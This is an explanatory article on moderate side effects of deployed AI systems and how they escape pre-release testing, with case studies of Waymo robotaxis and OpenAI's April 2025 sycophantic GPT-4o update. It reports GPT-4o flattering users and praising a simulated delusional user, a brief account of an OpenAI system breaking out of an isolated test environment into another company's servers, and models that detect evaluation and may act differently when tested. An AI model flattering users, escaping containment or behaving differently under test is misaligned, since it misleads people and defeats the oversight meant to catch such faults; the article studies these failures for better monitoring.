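# Non-catastrophic side effects of deployed AI systems and how they are detected after release

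## What counts as a non-catastrophic side effect, and why tests before release miss it

A side effect of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an unintended, undesired effect that accompanies what its makers wanted from the system or from a change to it. For example, a chatbot can answer a question correctly but also flatter the person who asked it, and a driverless taxi can bring its passenger home safely but block a street along the way. A side effect is non-catastrophic, or moderate, if it deserves correction but is not serious enough to require suspending the service. Developers test their systems before release but still miss these effects, partly because the tests cover too few cases to reveal rare ones and partly because nobody was looking for them.

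### Side effects of actions and side effects of updates

Much of the vocabulary for side effects comes from research on autonomous agents, such as robots and self-driving cars, which choose their own actions using an internal model of how the world responds. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) traces side effects to gaps in that model. No model covers everything, so an agent can carry out its task exactly as specified and still disturb something its designers left out of the model. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that completes its trip successfully but splashes pedestrians because it does not slow down for a puddle.

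Their other example really happened. The company nuTonomy, which had first launched its self-driving taxis in Singapore, began test drives in a Boston industrial park, where the cars encountered seagulls. According to The Drive's *NuTonomy’s Self-Driving Taxis Are Adapting to Seagulls, Other Boston-Area Quirks*, the software treated a single gull as small enough to ignore, but a dozen in the middle of the road looked like one large object that it could not identify. Quartz's *Seagulls*, which relies on reporting by Bloomberg, adds that the gulls could stop a car by standing in the street, because its quiet electric motor did not scare them. Engineers then programmed the cars to creep forward a little and startle the birds. In a progress report to the City of Boston, nuTonomy (2017) listed the gulls alongside speeding drivers and blocked intersections and wrote that its cars now identified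 them correctly.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, calls side effects "undesirable, unmodeled effects" of an agent's actions, which ties the term to what the model leaves out. But a company can know that its cars splash people, decide that the problem can wait, and release the cars anyway. The splashing is then foreseen but still unintended, and it makes more sense to keep calling it a side effect even after the company has identified it.

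Saisubramanian and colleagues also mention system and software upgrades as a cause of side effects, which gives the term a second sense. In the puddle case, the side effect results from an action, driving through water. A side effect can also result from a change to the system, when engineers improve one behaviour and make another worse. The two senses overlap, since an upgrade that makes a car brake later will cause more splashes, but finding the cause is quite different in each case. An update has a date, a list of changes and a previous version to compare with. Engineers can often undo it with a rollback, which means replacing the released version with the earlier one. If a car has splashed people since its first day on the road, there is no earlier version without the problem. Engineers can only compare the car's behaviour with that of a considerate driver, which is a disputable standard.

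### Seven properties

Saisubramanian and colleagues sort side effects by seven properties. The examples in this table are illustrations from cars and household robots.

| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From mild to safety-critical | A soaked pedestrian is worse off than one who merely hears a loud car, and far better off than one whom the car hits |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | A cleaning robot that pushes a chair aside can push it back; one that breaks a vase cannot repair it |
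| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | A car can slow down before a puddle, but on a flooded street it may splash someone at any speed |
| Frequency | Common or rare | nuTonomy's cars met gulls repeatedly in Boston |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Driving through the puddle soaks somebody only if somebody happens to be walking past |
| Observability | Fully, partly or not at all observable by the agent | A car with no sensor for spray registers nothing when it wets a pedestrian |
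| Exclusivity | Prevents the agent from completing its task, or does not | Gulls in the road stop the trip; the puddle does not |

The three researchers conjecture that most side effects are moderately severe, too serious to ignore but too mild to stop a deployment. They did not count cases, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because people seldom report the mild ones, while the severe ones make the news.

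Exclusivity matters because most tests of AI systems measure whether the system does its job, so they are better at catching side effects that interfere with the job than those that don't. When gulls stop a car, the trip fails and the completion rate drops, but the splash doesn't affect that rate. Low observability makes this worse because a car cannot log an event that none of its sensors pick up.

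The scheme fits robots better than chatbots. A chatbot produces text, and most of the text's effects are on the reader. The conversation record may not show that a reply was faintly annoying or left someone overconfident. In the table's terms, such an effect is at best partly observable, and it almost never prevents the system from completing the task.

### Where the line to catastrophic failure runs

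Moderate side effects differ from catastrophic failures in severity, frequency and the response they call for. A catastrophic failure can do unacceptable harm in a single event, so the reasonable response is to suspend the system until someone understands the cause. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records one such case from 2026, in which an OpenAI system that should have been confined to an isolated test environment used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. A moderate side effect does little harm each time it occurs, but the harm adds up with repetition.

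Suppose a chatbot gives a billion replies a day, and a side effect wastes one minute of the reader's time in 1% of them. That adds up to 10 million lost minutes, or about 19 years, every day. Few people lose enough time to complain. Moral philosophers disagree about whether ten million separate minutes are as bad as 19 years taken from one person, but even someone who thinks the two are quite different has a reason to want to prevent the loss.

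Suspending the service is usually the wrong remedy for such a side effect. In this example, if each of the other 990 million replies saved its reader one second, the service would save 16.5 million minutes a day, more than the side effect wastes. Switching it off would therefore leave people worse off on balance. Correcting the fault while the service keeps running would give them the whole benefit.

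The boundary between catastrophic and non-catastrophic side effects is not sharp. A splash that ruins one person's coat could make a cyclist swerve into traffic. Severity depends on who is affected, which a developer rarely knows in advance.

### The usual path to release

Companies differ in the details and the names they use, but a new version of a large AI service typically goes through roughly these steps.

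Testing starts with offline evaluation, in which developers run the model on a fixed set of tasks or prompts, without real users, and score the answers. This is cheap and repeatable, but it covers only what someone thought to write a task for. Next, experts from inside the company or hired for the purpose use the system freely and try to provoke bad behaviour. They can notice things that the scores don't measure, but there are few of them and they have limited time. The company then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users while the others keep the old one, and compares the two groups on measures such as ratings or how often people come back. In the staged rollout that follows, the new version handles a small share of traffic at first and more if nothing looks wrong, and the company continues to monitor it afterwards.

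The phrase "before release" is imprecise. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, starts the post-deployment period when a system is at least partly in operation, and counts any type of measurement as monitoring. By that definition, an A/B test counts as post-deployment monitoring. It runs on people who are using the system for their own purposes, so any side effect it finds has already reached some of them.

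Rao and colleagues, who drew on 87 papers and three workshops, regard testing before deployment as valuable but inherently limited. They argue that it mostly takes place in controlled environments and cannot reproduce the many ways people will interact with a system. AI outputs also vary, so the same input can produce very different behaviour each time. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, for the similar point that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

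Tests before release miss a side effect because it is too rare to appear in them, because it appears but nobody measures it, or because the conditions that produce it do not exist until the system is widely used.

### Too rare for the sample

Let p be the probability that a side effect appears in any one test. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing it in none of n tests is (1 − p)^n. A developer who wants to be 95% confident of seeing it at least once needs that chance to be no more than 0.05, which means

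n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. For a side effect that occurs in 1 reply in 10,000, that is about 30,000 tests.

If a side effect occurs in one of every 10,000 replies, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of missing it, and one who runs 10,000 tests still has a 37% chance of missing it. At a billion replies a day, the same effect would occur about 100,000 times on the first day.

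If a side effect never appears in n tests, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, a result that medical researchers call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. After a thousand clean tests, the rate could therefore still be 3 in 1,000, or three million of the billion replies.

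In the best-known application to AI, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash, which is again 3/p, to show with 95% confidence that its rate is at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, they conclude that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive such distances, and that test driving alone cannot provide the evidence.

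Many moderate side effects are easier to detect in testing than fatal crashes because they happen far more often. nuTonomy had completed about 100 miles of autonomous driving in its Boston industrial park when The Drive reported on the gulls. But 100 miles without a given nuisance would have ruled out, at 95% confidence, only a rate above about three per 100 miles.

The figure of 3/p is also a best case, because it holds only if graders recognise the effect whenever it appears, the tests resemble real use, and the effect is spread evenly over the tests. If graders spot the effect only half the time, the number of tests needed doubles, to 60,000 in the example. According to the drug-safety article, the rule applies to subgroups too. Suppose a chatbot misbehaves only in Welsh, and 1% of the test prompts are in Welsh. Then only 300 of 30,000 tests are relevant, and even if all 300 are clean,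 the chatbot could still misbehave in 1 of every 100 Welsh replies.

Seeing odd behaviour once in testing is not always enough to catch a problem, because an engineer may be unable to reproduce it and may reasonably move on. *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Progress Report Q3 2018* (2018), from Optimus Ride, another self-driving company, describes how hard it is to recreate an unusual situation, because the car may show the behaviour only after an exact sequence of inputs. It adds that when behaviour is probabilistic, passing a test once does not mean passing it every time.

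Side effects of updates raise a harder statistical problem. Often the new version only does more of something the old one already did, so a single instance proves nothing and the developer has to compare rates. Suppose the rate rises from 1 in 10,000 replies to 2 in 10,000. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the developer needs about 235,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. That is very large for an offline evaluation but small for an A/B test on a service with a billion replies a day, where 1% of the traffic supplies ten million replies daily. Rarity is therefore mainly an obstacle in the early steps of testing. If a company with many users is measuring the right thing, it can overcome that obstacle within hours of exposing some of them to the new version.

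### Common but unmeasured

Tests before release often miss a side effect because nobody is looking for it. Suppose a new chatbot ends half of its replies with a needless question. A tester who tries ten conversations has a 99.9% chance of seeing this at least once. But if the score sheet covers only accuracy, safety and speed, the tester has nowhere to record it. In the A/B test, people answer the needless questions, so the number of messages per user goes up, which may even look like an improvement.

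*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) names and formally defines the situation in which a system is failing but every measurement in place returns a value indistinguishable from normal. It has two versions. In the structural version, none of the available signals could reveal the failure, so the developer needs a different kind of measurement. In the incidental version, a suitable monitor would have worked but nobody had installed it. Bajaj's example from Pandey's study of AI agents in use fits the incidental version well. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five successive evaluations, so the system looked healthy by that measure, while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Measuring diversity would have revealed the drop.

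Air Canada's chatbot is a more everyday example. It told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip, under a policy that did not exist, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. In Bajaj's reading of the case, no component of the system compared the chatbot's claims with the actual policies before customers saw them. The wrong answer was fluent and plausible, and it passed all the existing checks.

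Bajaj classified public incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own post-mortems. Of the 36 she could verify, 53% were silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. That percentage is unreliable. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and even if the 36 cases were a random sample, the margin of error would run from about 37% to 68%. The sample is also far from random, because it can't include failures that nobody ever noticed, and failures that an alarm caught within minutes rarely end up in court. Some of the incidents were also severe. The cases do show that failures can go unnoticed for a long time in systems with working monitors.

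The same difficulty arises in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool the results of clinical trials, warns against taking "no serious adverse effects were seen" at face value and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. It also cautions that general quality-of-life scales are useful for measuring overall well-being but cannot replace a detailed look at particular harms. An overall satisfaction score in an A/B test has the same weakness, because users who are slightly irritated by one habit but pleased with everything else will give the new version a good rating.

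Measuring more is the right response to incidental blindness, but developers can only monitor for problems someone has thought of. A chatbot could start doing any number of things too often, and in hindsight every missing monitor seems easy to have added. Expert testers remain useful despite their tiny samples, partly because they can notice problems nobody thought to look for. For this to help, developers have to give testers' impressions some weight even when the metrics look good.

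### Absent until the system is in wide use

Some side effects cannot appear in tests because the conditions that cause them are absent. The underlying problem is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. Saisubramanian and colleagues count it among the causes of side effects. One example is nuTonomy's cars, which, according to The Drive, had not encountered flocks of gulls in Singapore. No number of extra test miles there would have helped, because the 3/p rule applies only if the effect can occur in the tests. Driving in Boston before offering rides there did help.

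Tests before release may also miss side effects if a model recognizes that it is being tested. Rao and colleagues note that researchers have found that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently in tests than after release.

Tests can also be too short. If a tool changes its users' habits, the change may take months, and a two-week A/B test will end long before it appears. The guide to adverse effects gives duration the same weight as sample size, saying reviewers should ask how many patients a trial studied "and for how long". If an effect takes half a year to develop, testing ten million users for one day can't replace testing a thousand users for a year.

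Other side effects appear only when many people use a system. A navigation app that sends one driver down a quiet lane has found a good shortcut, and every test with a single car will show that. But when the app sends two thousand drivers down the same lane, it causes a traffic jam for the people who live there. An A/B test can miss this too, because the jam delays drivers using the old and new versions of the app equally, so the test shows no difference.

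Tests before release can also miss side effects that appear only when changes are combined. A company that improves a service every week usually has several changes under way at once. It may adjust the model, the software that runs it, and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. Different teams may test each of these against last month's version of the others. Twenty changes make 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, so nobody tests them all. If two changes are harmless alone but cause problems together, they may first run together in production, where the system handles real requests. The engineers who then search for the cause will find that each change passed its own tests.

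## Robotaxis that disturb the people around them

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had more than 2,500 driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas at the end of 2025, according to *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters analysis published by Cyprus Mail. Some of their side effects only appear when many cars are on the road, or when two software changes interact. They also mostly affect people other than passengers. The neighbours, firefighters and schoolchildren in the following episodes never chose to use the service and could not rate it in an app, so even a perfect measure of rider satisfaction would have missed the effects on them.

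### Horns at four in the morning

In summer 2024, Waymo's cars waited and recharged between rides in a San Francisco parking lot next to a block of flats. Randol White, who lives in the flats, told the Los Angeles Times that he was glad of the cars at first, because the baseball crowds who used to park there could be rowdy (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, 2024). Then the cars began honking at each other at all hours, starting on 28 July according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*.

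Waymo's robotaxis woke people living near their San Francisco depot because of a safety rule. A Waymo car honks when it detects another car reversing towards it, according to Digitpatrox's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*, a copy of a story from The Verge. On a street, the horn warns a driver who may not have looked behind. In the depot's lot, the reversing car was usually another Waymo with nobody in it. A test with one Waymo and one careless human driver would have shown the rule working well, because the problem appeared only when Waymo parked many of its cars together near people's bedrooms.

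Neighbours noticed the honking first. One of them, White, contacted Waymo but heard nothing back, according to Futurism's *Incessant Honking*. The Drive's *Waymo robotaxis keep waking up neighbors with 4 am honking spree* reported that, after local journalists took up the story, a spokesperson said the company had identified the cause and was working on a fix. IoT World Today's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Get Software Update, Silences Honking* (2024) reported the update on 16 August, 19 days after the honking began. The headline was premature, since NewsNation counted at least two updates and still found cars honking. Digitpatrox reported that the patch seemed to have silenced the horns in the lot itself, but several cars missed the lot on the first night and neighbours still heard honks overnight. The source for that first night was Sophia Tung, who ran a YouTube livestream of the lot.

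Exclusivity is the most important of the seven properties of side effects here, since the honking did not stop any car from parking or recharging. The effect was also mild, frequent and avoidable. It was only partly observable, because a car can log each use of its horn but can't detect whether the noise woke someone. Even so, a nightly count of horn use at each lot would have revealed the problem almost immediately.

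### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car first asks a remote human agent for confirmation and waits for the answer. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than the agents could answer them, and cars stood still at junctions with their hazard lights on.

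Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state agencies that license robotaxis. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion as well as by dark traffic lights. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. This is consistent with the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) count of 63 or more retrievals. The SFCTA also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with cars.

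The rule suited single cars but failed for a fleet because a power cut makes the cars' requests arrive together. On most days, cars run into confusing junctions at different times, so the requests are spread out. Suppose Waymo has 20 agents and each request takes one of them 30 seconds, so that together they can answer 40 requests a minute. If the cars send 30 a minute, none waits long, but if they send 50, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. The real numbers are unknown because Waymo declined to tell the city how many agents it has per car.

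Stationary cars then make the congestion worse for the others. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation rule out of caution in its early deployment, and that the rule worked during smaller outages. This is plausible, because a single car at a dark junction would have got its answer promptly, so tests of that kind would not have revealed the fault. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, still thinks Waymo should have foreseen the problem. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), she calls the blackout "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon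 University, recommends mock disaster drills in the same article, but a drill with ten cars would probably have gone smoothly. To find the fault, Waymo would have had to send its agents as many simulated requests as the whole fleet could generate, which it could have done without waiting for a blackout.

Residents noticed the stalled cars before Waymo recognised a wider problem. The first complaint reached the city's 311 line at about 2:30 p.m., according to Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, apparently a copy of a local news story. Waymo began calling some cars back at about 3 p.m. because its depots had lost power, but it dates the surge in requests to about 5 p.m. and suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted the company's co-chief executive nine minutes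 earlier about a car blocking a fire engine. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-services hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

By then some of the stops were more than a nuisance. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the PG&E substation. Waiting at a junction was mild or safety-critical depending on who was behind the car. Unlike the honking, it also stopped the cars from completing their trips, so it showed up in Waymo's own data. But the company had no alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its January filing says that it has since added one, and that it can now mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Waymo announced changes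 three days after the power cut and within six weeks reported that these two were in place.

Events other than power cuts can also affect many robotaxis at once. On the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars idling in gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

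### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed down or stopped for these buses and then drove past them. Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, published. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After the change, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting behind a school bus as an obstacle to the bus. The older feature, which had not caused this problem before, then moved the car out of the way.

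Waymo's own monitoring detected the first event that the company attributes to this fault. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it before the bus had folded in its stop arm. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. By then the regulator, NHTSA, had opened its own investigation, described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It did so on 17 October, after a media report about a car in Atlanta that had stopped and then driven around a bus while children were getting off. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

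The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. By 20 November, the district had found 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, or about 1.5 a week. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., as Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports. Four days later, an NHTSA official emailed the company to ask whether it would comply (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo would not comply. It believed that its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

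Waymo installed the main fix between 5 and 17 November, completing the repair eight weeks after the first known event. On 2 December it decided to issue a recall. Waymo owned all 3,067 vehicles and had already updated every one when it filed the papers. A recall like this does not change how the cars drive, but it puts the company's account of the fault and the remedy on the public record, where the regulator can compare it with how the cars behave afterwards.

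The district's lawyer complained of five more violations after Waymo's reassurance of 5 November, in a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since the rollout took 12 days. The rollout cannot explain the violation of 12 January 2026, which brought the district's count to 24 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

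The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published preliminary findings about that case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove on. Human confirmation was wrong in this case, whereas in San Francisco it had been too slow. A software fix for the cars' predictions would not have prevented this. There may also have been earlier causes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools count their nine violations from May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed.

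On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging compared with 1.5 violations a week, but those months include the summer holidays, and a car only gets a citation if a camera or a police officer catches the violation.

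The school-bus fault is a recurring side effect that became safety-critical. Repeated honking causes lost sleep, but each time a car passes a stopped school bus it might hit a child, so repetition makes a catastrophe more likely. In one Austin case, a car moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo stresses that no collisions occurred, but by the rule of three, 24 passings without a collision rule out only a collision rate above about 12% per passing.

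A better argument for Waymo is that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working throughout. This surely lowered the risk, but an accident in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 suggests that some risk remained. A child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school, apparently with no school bus involved. Waymo says its car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, but it still hit her, causing minor injuries. Drivers have to stay still beside a school bus because a child can step out too close for anyone to stop in time.

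This side effect was no longer moderate by January at the latest, if "moderate" means that it does not justify suspending the service. The first fix had clearly not been enough, and the district was asking for a partial suspension of about eight hours on school days.

### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo's main defence is that human drivers are worse. When it announced the recall, it claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the cars were also better than people around school buses, adding that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. Austin has far more human drivers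 than Waymos, so comparing totals proves little. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which Peña did not give. Still, human drivers set a low standard, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo.

If the crash figures are roughly right, taking the cars off the road would lead to more injuries, because many passengers would travel with human drivers instead. That is a strong argument against a general suspension, but a much weaker reply to people complaining about noise or blocked streets. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving but also create new problems for city agencies and emergency crews.

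Crash rates, which divide the number of crashes by the number of miles driven, miss disturbances that don't involve a collision. A robotaxi honking in a parking lot adds no crashes and almost no miles. If one gets stuck at a junction and delays an ambulance, a patient elsewhere may be harmed, but that patient would not appear in a crash report. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus raises the crash rate only if it hits someone.

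The rate is also an average over time, so it hides problems that affect many of a fleet's cars at once. Waymo's 1,593 long stops happened within 11 hours, during an emergency. Spread over a year, they would have amounted to four or five a day across the city, and few people would have noticed. Human drivers make more mistakes overall, but large numbers of them are rarely stopped at the same time waiting for a response from the same office.

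California can track blocked streets through the count of two-minute stops in Waymo's filing. Waymo treats its regular reports of that figure as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company was still withholding the number for the power cut in early January. Waymo released it three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, its representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

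## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it praises its users or agrees with them where an honest answer would not. ChatGPT's users could give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI had used these ratings to train the new version, which probably helped cause the flattery. OpenAI then tested that version on a small group of users, who liked it.

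### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two posts on the episode. Staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began rolling back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

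Users noticed the flattery right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times). In a worse case, a user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised their clarity and self-trust (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI says the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

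OpenAI didn't say in either of its posts what share of replies were sycophantic. Many people were exposed in any case, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The effect was a nuisance for someone joking about cereal but could be dangerous for someone losing touch with reality. OpenAI could correct it without switching ChatGPT off, so for most users it was a moderate side effect.

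### How several good changes added up to a bad one

To make an update, OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal partly determines what the model learns.

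The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how a signal can lose its influence without anyone altering it. Suppose the model writes two replies to a bad business plan. The primary signal gives the honest reply 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5, while the ratings signal gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If ratings make up 20% of the total score, the honest reply wins by 0.64 to 0.56. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.62 to 0.58. The replies tie when ratings make up one third. Suppose that two separate changes each add a signal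 with the same preferences as the ratings signal and a weight of 20%. The honest reply wins when engineers test either change alone, but the flattering reply wins when the changes are combined. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment", and its post reports no experiment in which engineers retrained the model without the new signal. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The explanation is plausible because it gives a mechanism, but the mechanism alone does not show how much each change contributed.

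### How the update passed review

Offline evaluations measured mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, which is unsurprising because a model can solve an equation correctly and still flatter the user. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

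OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly looked for direct harm by a malicious user. They also covered high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. Someone who asks for an opinion on a café is not malicious, and encouraging them breaks no rule about dangerous content. OpenAI was developing tests for hallucination and deception, but it mainly used them to track progress rather than to block a launch.

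The third check was hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

In the A/B test, OpenAI compared ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidates this way and that the winner, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to come back every day.

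OpenAI then had to choose between good metrics and its testers' unease, and it released the update because users had responded well. The choice was understandable at the time, because a few experts may share a taste that most people don't have, and a vague sense that something is off gives engineers nothing specific to fix. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, later said that some users had appreciated the model's outgoing personality.

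But the A/B test measured whether people liked the model, while the experts judged whether it behaved as OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's published guidelines, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy. A million more satisfied users in the test would have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the model without showing whether it was honest. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, the software developer Willison (2025) writes that the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers. OpenAI has also called the decision wrong.

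### Why flattery raises the score

Thumbs-down ratings help detect many faults, such as code that crashes, because the user notices the problem and can report it. They are less useful for detecting undeserved praise. Someone whose business idea was overpraised may never find out, or may find out only months later, when the business has failed and the conversation is forgotten.

Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot about a business plan, and 60 of the plans are sound and 40 are bad. An honest version of the chatbot praises the sound plans and criticises the bad ones, while a flattering version praises them all. Everyone rates the reply, and 80% of people who get praise give it a thumbs-up, compared with 40% of those who get criticism.

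| | Honest version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 100 | 60 |
| Thumbs-up | 64 | 80 |
| Thumbs-down | 36 | 20 |

The flattering version gives bad advice to 40 people, but complaints fall by almost half. If the company uses the ratings to detect problems, it will conclude that the new version is better. If it also uses them as a reward, training will push the model further toward flattery.

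Experimental evidence suggests that people prefer flattery. A study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues tested 11 leading models, including GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model reduced willingness to apologise or resolve a conflict by up to 28%, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Participants still preferred the sycophantic models, and the researchers said that the feature that causes harm also drives engagement, according to WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users, says new study* (2026).

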